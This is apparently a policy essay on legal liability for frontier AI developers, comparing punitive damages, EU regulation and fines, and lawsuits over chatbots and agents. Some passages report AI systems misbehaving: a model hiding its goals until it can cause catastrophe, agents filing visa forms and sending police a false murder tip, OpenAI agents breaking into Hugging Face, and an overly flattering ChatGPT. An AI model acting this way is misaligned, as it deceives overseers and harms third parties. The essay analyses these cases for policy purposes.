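The award might need to be higher. If only one in four equally dangerous systems revealed its flaw in a small accident, a $2 billion award would make developers expect to pay an average of $500 million per system. By the usual rule for punitive damages, the court should then award $8 billion. Few companies could pay that, so the proposal reduces the problem of limited assets but does not eliminate it.

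*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) raises four objections. The use of punitive damages would be unprecedented and might violate the American constitutional right to due process. Accidents that indicate a larger risk might be hard to find. Courts would estimate the risk inconsistently and without using all the available information. The signal to developers would be so indirect that they might prefer to invest in good lawyers.

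The third objection is serious. If one court put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and another at 0.002%, the punitive damages would differ by a factor of 100. Weil replies that regulators must also estimate the risk when they decide how strict to be, and that a jury will know more because it can examine how the system failed. That is a good argument for waiting until after an accident to estimate the risk, but expert regulators could use the same evidence. Trout's own proposal, the risk-based fee, would face the same disagreement over risk estimates.

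Weil acknowledges that his proposal depends on warning shots, smaller accidents that come before a catastrophe. If a model hid its goals until it could do enormous damage, there would be no earlier accident for courts to punish. Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk, for example by training a model to behave well in the situations most likely to lead to a lawsuit. Weil answered in a discussion of the idea that the formula should give heavy weight to how closely the small harm is correlated with the large risk. A court would find that correlation difficult to measure.

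Another possible problem is that recent incidents look like warnings of more serious harm, but hardly anyone suffered a loss for which they could sue. Kahn reports, for example, that an internal Anthropic agent tried to fill in American visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The forms were incomplete and the tip went to spam, so neither attempt achieved much. In Europe, even Hugging Face would have no claim under the directive, so a court would have no award to which it could add punitive damages.

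Weil's proposal is for the United States, where he thinks state courts could adopt it without new legislation, although current doctrine usually requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages. The EU directive does not provide for such damages, so European legislators would have to pass a new law, and would probably also have to let companies or a public body bring the claim.

### Liability compared with regulation and fines

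*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability with safety rules on four grounds: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. The working-paper version (Shavell, 1983) concludes that society should control typical accidents mainly through liability, but should directly restrict activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment.

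For frontier AI, one reason to prefer liability to regulation is that developers usually understand their models better than regulators do. Liability also costs little to administer as long as accidents are rare, because courts are needed only after someone is hurt. But developers may leave claims unpaid or escape a lawsuit, which favours regulation. Both risks are greatest for the most severe harms.

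Shavell's formal model also covers using liability and regulation together. A regulator that cannot tell companies apart sets one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous. Liability can then make the dangerous ones do more than the standard requires. But if companies expect to pay for too little of the harm, none of them goes beyond the standard, and adding liability to regulation makes no difference.

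An internalised share of around 1% could easily be too low. In the pathogen example, liability makes the developer halve the risk once. If a regulator required the developer to halve it twice, and checked that it had, the threat of damages would not add any precautions. Liability would still matter where the regulator had missed a danger or failed to enforce its rules.

Weil disagrees that regulation should take the lead, arguing that agencies know too little to write good rules for frontier models and that rules are better at spreading established practices than at making companies look for new ones. This is a stronger argument against a detailed checklist than against Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks without specifying every method. However, such a broad duty gives a developer room to argue that it has done enough.

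The Act's fines give developers some reason to comply with that duty. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach. For a developer with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum is €900 million, almost three times the expected damages in the pathogen case. The Commission can impose a fine even if no outbreak has occurred.

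The difference is larger when the developer is deciding on its safeguards, because the outbreak is unlikely. If the pathogen case has a 1% chance of happening, the developer's expected damages are €3.2 million. If it also believes that weak safeguards create a 5% chance of a fine at a tenth of the maximum, its expected costs rise by €4.5 million. The developer might also be fined within a few years, while the managers who chose the safeguards still work there.

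The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If Europe provided a quarter of the €30 billion turnover, each month off the European market could cost the developer up to €625 million in revenue. A developer that takes this threat seriously has a much stronger reason to comply than it would from the fine alone.

All this depends on enforcement. The Commission has had these powers only since August 2026, and a developer that expects it to act slowly or give in to political pressure will discount the fine as it would a distant lawsuit. The maximum fine is also the same whether weak safeguards could lead to ten deaths or ten million, whereas uncapped damages increase with the number of victims until they exceed what the developer can pay.

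*When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* (Nannini, 2025) explains that the Commission designed the withdrawn AI Liability Directive to complement the AI Act, which offers little redress when a system causes harm despite complying with the rules. In April 2025, Axel Voss and Brando Benifei reminded the Commission that negotiators had dropped some safeguards from the Act on the promise that the directive would cover them. Without the directive, the Act's fines have to do more to deter developers from causing business losses, such as the €3 billion in the agent case, than legislators intended.

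## Evidence from other industries and from AI companies

All these calculations assume that a company notices how much it can expect to pay in damages and changes its products accordingly. Economists have tested that assumption mainly in American industries where liability rose or fell suddenly.

### Small aircraft

The liability of American small-aircraft manufacturers rose steeply and then partly disappeared. Their annual spending on product liability claims grew from $24 million to $210 million between 1976 and 1986. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, report that Andrew Craig and Robert Martin separately looked for a matching improvement in safety and that neither found one. The fatal accident rate fell quickly in the 1950s and 1960s and more slowly after 1970, when manufacturers faced strict liability. This is not conclusive, because the easiest safety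 improvements may have come first.

Liability may even have made flying more dangerous. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, attribute a 90% fall in sales of new planes to the rising cost of claims. People kept flying old planes, and the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers turned to homebuilt planes, which crash more often. Liability could similarly make AI more dangerous if it delayed a safer model and customers kept using the old one.

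In 1994, Congress barred product liability claims over small aircraft more than 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) uses this age limit to study what happens when owners lose the right to sue. A manufacturer cannot redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago, so a sudden change in accidents at that age must come from the plane's owners and pilots.

An earlier draft of the study, *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008), used a sample of 20,000 aircraft observed between 1982 and 2003. Because accidents are rare, Helland and Tabarrok chose half the sample from planes that had crashed at least once, then weighted the results to correct for this. *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Tabarrok, Marginal Revolution, 2013) gives the published result, which is that the end of liability reduced the probability of an accident by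 about 13.6%. Owners flew the exempt planes less often, and less often at night. They were also more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans.

This is a careful study of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay. But it holds the manufacturers' choices fixed, so it can't show whether liability makes them design safer products. The effect on owners also has little parallel in the pathogen case, where the victims could have done almost nothing to prevent the attack. The effect is more relevant to a business deciding whether to give an agent access to its network, but that business has no claim under the directive, so it already has a reason to be careful.

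Liability most clearly affected whether the manufacturers sold small planes at all. According to the 2008 draft, Cessna and Beech left the market because of liability and returned soon after Congress limited it.

### Medical implants and devices

A supplier can also leave a market because of lawsuits over its customers' products. In the 1980s, DuPont sold a polymer to Vitek, the leading American manufacturer of jaw implants. The implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which could afford to pay. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials to manufacturers of many kinds of implants.

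*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that liability risk for companies supplying implant materials greatly reduced innovation in medical implants but had no significant effect on the suppliers' own patenting. A 2019 draft of the paper (Galasso and Luo, 2019) put the fall in implant patents at 36% relative to patents for other medical devices. That figure excludes jaw and breast implants, so it does not simply reflect the scandals over those products. American companies' patenting also fell relative to foreign companies', which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. Congress exempted the suppliers in 1998, and implant patenting recovered four to five years later.

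Like DuPont, a frontier developer sells a general-purpose input to thousands of companies, some of which are small and work in dangerous fields. Under the directive, a patient can claim the full loss from the developer if a flaw in its model made another company's product defective. If hospital software accounts for 1% of the developer's revenue but most of its expected liability, the developer may stop supplying the companies that make it.

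Withdrawal would prevent some accidents like the agent case, but it would not make the model any safer, and patients would lose any benefit from the software. Galasso and Luo valued the missing implants at $4.1 billion a year or more, though they did not subtract the benefit of any injuries avoided. Withdrawal would also do little about the pathogen case, because attackers do not identify themselves as a separate group of customers.

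Some evidence suggests that liability can encourage innovation. In 1993, Viscusi and Moore compared large American companies in the 1980s and found that those spending more on liability insurance also spent more on research and development. Liability makes new products more expensive to sell, but it also makes safer designs more valuable, and on this evidence the second effect was larger. However, the comparison is weak because a company with a risky product may need more insurance and more research even if neither causes the other. Research spending is also a poor measure of safety.

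Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, came closer to measuring safety. They followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. A company was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new device while it faced large-scale litigation over that type of device. The litigation lasted about seven years on average, and applications recovered from around the second year after it ended.

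Devices introduced during and after the litigation seem to have been safer. They had fewer reports of death and injury, and these reports made up a smaller share of all reported problems. But Galasso and Luo did not know how many patients used each device, so lower use may explain some of the drop in reports.

A seven-year slowdown would be a serious problem for AI because it would outlast several generations of models. Companies probably waited partly because lawyers could present a redesign as evidence that the old product was defective. The directive reduces this risk, since an update alone does not make the older version defective. Its rule on missing safety updates also gives a developer a reason to act before the case ends.

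Galasso and Luo also found that more public reports of device problems made a lawsuit more likely. The 5.8 million reports that the American regulator kept out of its public database between 1999 and 2019 had no such effect. Article 55 of the AI Act doesn't require anyone to publish developers' reports of serious incidents. If these reports stay confidential, victims may never learn that others suffered the same harm.

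### Whether liability adds to market forces and regulation

Polinsky and Shavell argue that product liability improves safety only to the extent that it adds to what companies would provide anyway. A company whose product hurts its customers loses sales, and it often has to satisfy a regulator too. Car makers adopted electronic stability control, which helps prevent skidding, partly because buyers wanted it. If neither buyers nor regulators recognize the value of a shield that stops a lawnmower from throwing stones, liability could do more to get it adopted, though a court might not recognize its value either.

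Their evidence includes the aircraft studies and work by John Graham on cars. Graham found no measurable effect of liability on American road deaths between 1950 and 1988. He also examined five safety problems, including the Ford Pinto's exploding fuel tank, and concluded that manufacturers had responded mainly to regulators and to fears about their reputations. He found that liability was not necessary for any of the improvements, though it may have hastened some. Another study found that lawsuits over a childhood vaccine rose from an average of two a year to 217 within a decade, but the vaccine did not change.

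Polinsky and Shavell compare these small benefits with the cost of the system. They find that the two sides spent more than a dollar on legal expenses for every dollar that reached a victim. They conclude that the case for product liability is weak for many widely sold products.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that the evidence is much too thin to justify abolishing a body of law. There were only a few studies, their data were rough, and two earlier reviews of them had reached no firm conclusion. Goldberg and Zipursky also cite research that Polinsky and Shavell had neglected. In 1983, George Eads and Peter Reuter interviewed executives at large companies and found that liability influenced design more than regulation or reputation did, although companies often couldn't tell from it what to change.

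Aircraft and vaccines are also unusual products. Much of what makes a plane safe is also needed for it to fly, so a manufacturer would work hard to prevent crashes even if nobody could sue. A vaccine maker has few alternative designs and needs official approval for each.

Market forces can be slow, too. Goldberg and Zipursky give the example of defective Firestone tyres, which probably killed several hundred people over several years before the company recalled them. They add that lawsuits often produce the news stories that frighten customers and regulators. Without the lawsuits, market forces and regulation might weaken. Polinsky and Shavell accept that this can happen but give it little weight.

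The most damaging objection is that the studies don't test Polinsky and Shavell's broader doubt, which is whether injured customers should be able to sue at all. The studies examine what happened when strict liability was added to negligence law. But this makes them more relevant to the directive, which also supplements national laws under which people can already sue for negligence. If strict liability added little to the safety of American cars, the directive may add little to the safety of consumer chatbots.

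The pathogen case is different because Polinsky and Shavell's argument covers only injuries to customers. They think liability is more justified when a company injures strangers, such as fishermen who lose income after an oil spill, because strangers cannot punish the company by buying less.

The aircraft comparison fits misalignment better than misuse. An agent that ignores its instructions is a bad product, rather like a plane that crashes, so customers will pay for some protection against misalignment. They have less reason to pay for protection against misuse, because a chatbot that helps a terrorist may work well for everyone else. Liability therefore adds more to a developer's incentive to prevent misuse, but only if the expected damages are high enough to affect the developer's decisions.

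### Reputation and the European evidence

In his study for the European Parliament, Bertolini reaches a similar view to Polinsky and Shavell. He argues that liability rules don't measurably affect what companies spend on safety before an accident, but reputation does. Lawsuits are slow and their outcomes uncertain, while customers and investors react as soon as they hear of a defect. His example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice because of a flaw in its flight control system. Boeing's share price fell at once, and the company had to correct the flaw long before any court could have ruled.

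The example also shows the limits of reputation as an incentive. Boeing had one of the most valuable reputations in manufacturing when it designed the plane, and that did not prevent the first crash. The plane then stayed in service for more than four months, until the second crash. Reputation seems to have forced a repair once the danger was obvious, but a later repair helps little if the first accident is a disease outbreak.

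A study by Helland and Tabarrok found that accidents became less likely after the American aircraft law of 1994. Bertolini cites the study to support his argument, but writes that the number of accidents was unaltered 20 years later. Correcting this does not help the case for deterrence, because the improvement came from owners and pilots. But the study also does not show that manufacturers would have been just as careful without liability for their newer planes.

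Bertolini's evidence for Europe is a comparison with the number of lawsuits in the United States. Polinsky and Shavell estimate that Americans filed about 79,000 product liability cases in 2006. The Commission's consultants estimated 209 to 452 court cases a year in the EU. The American figure is roughly 175 to 380 times higher, although the two estimates do not count cases in the same way. Bertolini considers it implausible that product safety differs by nearly that much, and concludes that litigation and safety are unrelated.

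Many companies sell the same product on both continents, which weakens this argument. If a manufacturer makes a car safer because it fears American juries, European drivers benefit too, and a comparison between the two markets will show no difference. A better test would compare European injuries before and after the 1985 directive took effect, but the Commission has no figures on how many people in the EU are injured by defective products.

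### Lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm

The chatbot company Character.AI announced new protections for minors within days of lawsuits from families. Megan Garcia sued on 22 October 2024, almost eight months after her son's death. The same day, the company announced protections including changes to reduce sensitive content and a notice after an hour of use. Two Texas families sued that December, and three days later Character.AI announced a separate model for teenagers and promised parental controls.

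The first lawsuit against OpenAI over a teenager's suicide had a similar effect. Matthew and Maria Raine sued on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. OpenAI acknowledged the same day that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A week later it promised parental controls, which it introduced on 29 September.

The timing makes it very likely that the lawsuits had some effect, but other pressures grew at the same time. Texas opened an investigation into Character.AI on the day the company announced its model for teenagers. In early September 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware warned OpenAI about the safety of young users, and both had a say in its restructuring plans. A few days later, the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, demanded information from OpenAI, Character.AI and others.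 Bereaved parents then testified in the Senate.

Causes other than the lawsuits are most plausible for the most drastic change. In late October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop minors from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots by 25 November. California had just adopted a law on companion chatbots, and two senators had proposed banning them for minors the day before the announcement. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators, and did not mention the lawsuits. Its explanation is weak evidence either way, because a company being sued has an obvious reason not to present a safety change as a response to the lawsuits.

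OpenAI also made some changes without being sued. In April 2025, it withdrew an update within days because users complained that ChatGPT had become too flattering. In early August, three weeks before the Raines sued, it introduced reminders to take breaks during long sessions.

The lawsuits probably hastened changes to chatbots that other pressures might have produced eventually, as Graham thought lawsuits had done for some cars. They also generated much of the publicity. Journalists could quote Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT because his parents had put them in a court document. So even if OpenAI acted to protect its reputation, liability law had helped put that reputation at risk.

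Most of the early changes were fairly cheap. Parental controls take some engineering work and lose the company few customers. Character.AI made a more expensive change when it excluded minors from its main product, 13 months after Garcia sued and while legislators were threatening to require it.

### Lawsuits over OpenAI's agents

By contrast, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company tightened security before the first lawsuit. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). Within about a month, it had paused some internal work on Astra, an unreleased model, until it could put stronger security controls in place. The first lawsuit came on 29 September.

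Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, reports OpenAI's statement that the new controls required "substantial engineering work" and had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The directive would have given OpenAI almost no reason to spend this money, since Hugging Face could not have claimed for its losses. OpenAI may still have feared claims under American law, but it had other reasons to act. It could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy, at which a model could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Legislators were also preparing an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, after Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

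A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, filed the September lawsuit against OpenAI, rather than Hugging Face itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the nonprofit accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law by entering Hugging Face's systems without permission and taking or using data. It also relies on a Californian rule, in force since January 2026, that bars a developer from defending itself by arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the nonprofit's allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control. OpenAI calls the lawsuit completely without merit.

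The nonprofit is seeking a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Such an order could affect OpenAI's behaviour more than damages would, because the intrusion did limited financial harm. The directive gives injured people only a right to compensation. A European consumer organisation could bring a representative action for an order to stop a practice, but only to protect consumers.

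The state of California sued OpenAI in November. The company responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). Unlike a claimant under the directive, a state does not need to have suffered a loss of its own, so it can act on a near miss.

Hugging Face may not have needed to sue. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* points out that a company can recover its losses privately. Large businesses that depend on each other often settle this way, and such payments could deter a developer without leaving a public record.

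The three sequences compare as follows:

| Harm | First lawsuit | Main change | Timing of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of Garcia's son, February 2024 | October 2024 | First new protections for minors, October 2024 | Same day as the lawsuit |
| Death of Adam Raine, April 2025 | August 2025 | Parental controls, September 2025 | Five weeks after the lawsuit |
| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | September 2026 | Pause in some work on Astra, August 2026 | At least a month before the lawsuit |

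It is not clear that developers have responded faster to routine injuries than to severe risks. OpenAI acted sooner after the intrusion than after Adam Raine's death. The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI could investigate its own agents immediately but may not have known about the death until his parents sued.

Developers also took some precautions against severe harm before anyone had been hurt. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons when it released Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI took similar steps for its ChatGPT agent two months later. Neither was responding to a lawsuit, and the expected damages calculated for the pathogen case are hardly large enough to explain the effort. The companies' own safety policies required these steps, and concern about the risk itself seems to have motivated those policies.

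Liability appears to have contributed more to the protections for minors than to the safeguards against severe harm. Lawsuits plausibly hastened the protections for minors, but developers introduced the main safeguards against severe harm before anyone had suffered such harm and had grounds to sue. Liability could have more influence after a real disaster, as it did for chatbots after the first deaths.

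The directive cannot have had much influence on any of these decisions, because it did not yet apply to any model. Companies sometimes prepare for a law in advance, but OpenAI's reported reasons for pausing work on Astra concerned the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Better evidence of an effect would be a developer citing the directive to explain a design choice, or giving Europeans a safeguard that Americans did not get. A rush to release models just before 9 December 2026 would also suggest that developers took the directive seriously, but not that it made their models safer.

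### What developers say about liability

Developers' lobbying also suggests how much liability matters to them. In April 2026, OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would protect developers from some claims over what it calls critical harms. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) lists these as events that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, property losses of $1 billion or more, and AI-assisted development of biological and similar weapons. The protection would cover only developers that had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports.

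A bill like this would reverse the incentive that uncapped liability is supposed to create. Suppose a careless but not reckless developer has published its reports, and its model fails and kills people whose families could each claim $1 million. The developer might owe $99 million if 99 people died, but could be protected from liability if 100 did. Liability would give it a strong reason to prevent the smaller accident and almost none to prevent the larger one. The developer would also have a reason to publish the reports, but that is much easier than making a model safe.

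By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's *Strict Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026) proposes making a frontier developer liable for all catastrophic harm that its model causes. Several developers in the same chain would each be liable for the full amount. For these largest disasters only, victims would not have to prove that the model was defective, which is the hardest part of a European claim.

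OpenAI has been more welcoming to regulation. In August 2026, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, which requires large AI companies to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. OpenAI had lobbied against the law a year earlier, but now wanted it to make companies monitor models during training and testing and strengthen their cybersecurity. One expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could also help OpenAI keep its lead by creating an obstacle for competitors.

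These positions are consistent with a preference for predictable costs, since a company can budget for monitoring more easily than for a jury's verdict after a disaster. OpenAI's support for a limit on liability suggests that it does not regard American liability as trivial. This is not strong evidence, because supporting a bill takes little money or effort.

After the Hugging Face incident, Sam Altman reportedly suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks. This may not be the change of position it appears to be, because a liability framework can protect developers as well as make them pay, as in the Illinois bill.

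Anthropic has at times preferred liability to regulation. In 2024, when California was considering an earlier safety bill, SB 1047, the company asked legislators to focus on deterring harm by holding developers responsible for the results, and to reduce the state's powers to act before harm occurred. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has more recently warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. A developer that doesn't know what it might owe may take extra care, or may wait for the first judgments.

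### How far the American evidence applies to Europe

Nearly all this evidence comes from the United States, where suing a manufacturer is more attractive than in the EU. Juries there can award large sums for pain and suffering, and sometimes punitive damages. Goldberg and Zipursky note that lawyers typically work for 25% to 40% of the proceeds, so plaintiffs can sue without paying in advance. Plaintiffs who lose do not normally have to pay the other side's lawyers. Bertolini attributes the small number of European cases largely to differences like these, rather than to how the law defines a defect.

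The good and bad effects of high liability should therefore be weaker in Europe. A developer is unlikely to withdraw from the European hospital market, as DuPont withdrew from implants, over awards the size of those European courts make. It is also less likely to redesign a product because of them. Moral hazard should be smaller too, because public healthcare pays for most treatment whether or not the patient can sue.

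Publicity from a lawsuit could carry over to Europe better than the damages. Garcia and the Raines became well known within hours of suing, long before any court had considered what their claims were worth. A European family that sued could attract the same attention, and the directive's disclosure rules could help it obtain the developer's internal records. But European courts often restrict access to case documents, so journalists might see much less of the evidence than they did in the Raines' case.

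American regulators can also reduce liability in a way the directive does not allow. In 2008, the Supreme Court ruled that patients generally could not sue under state law over the design of medical devices that had passed the strictest federal review. Galasso and Luo found that litigation over those devices then fell.

Europeans already benefit from American lawsuits when a developer changes a product for everyone, as OpenAI did when it offered parental controls to all ChatGPT users. The directive may add little as long as American liability is the larger threat. It would matter more if American states adopted limits like those in the Illinois bill, because Article 15 would still prevent European governments from capping what a developer owes to people injured in the EU.
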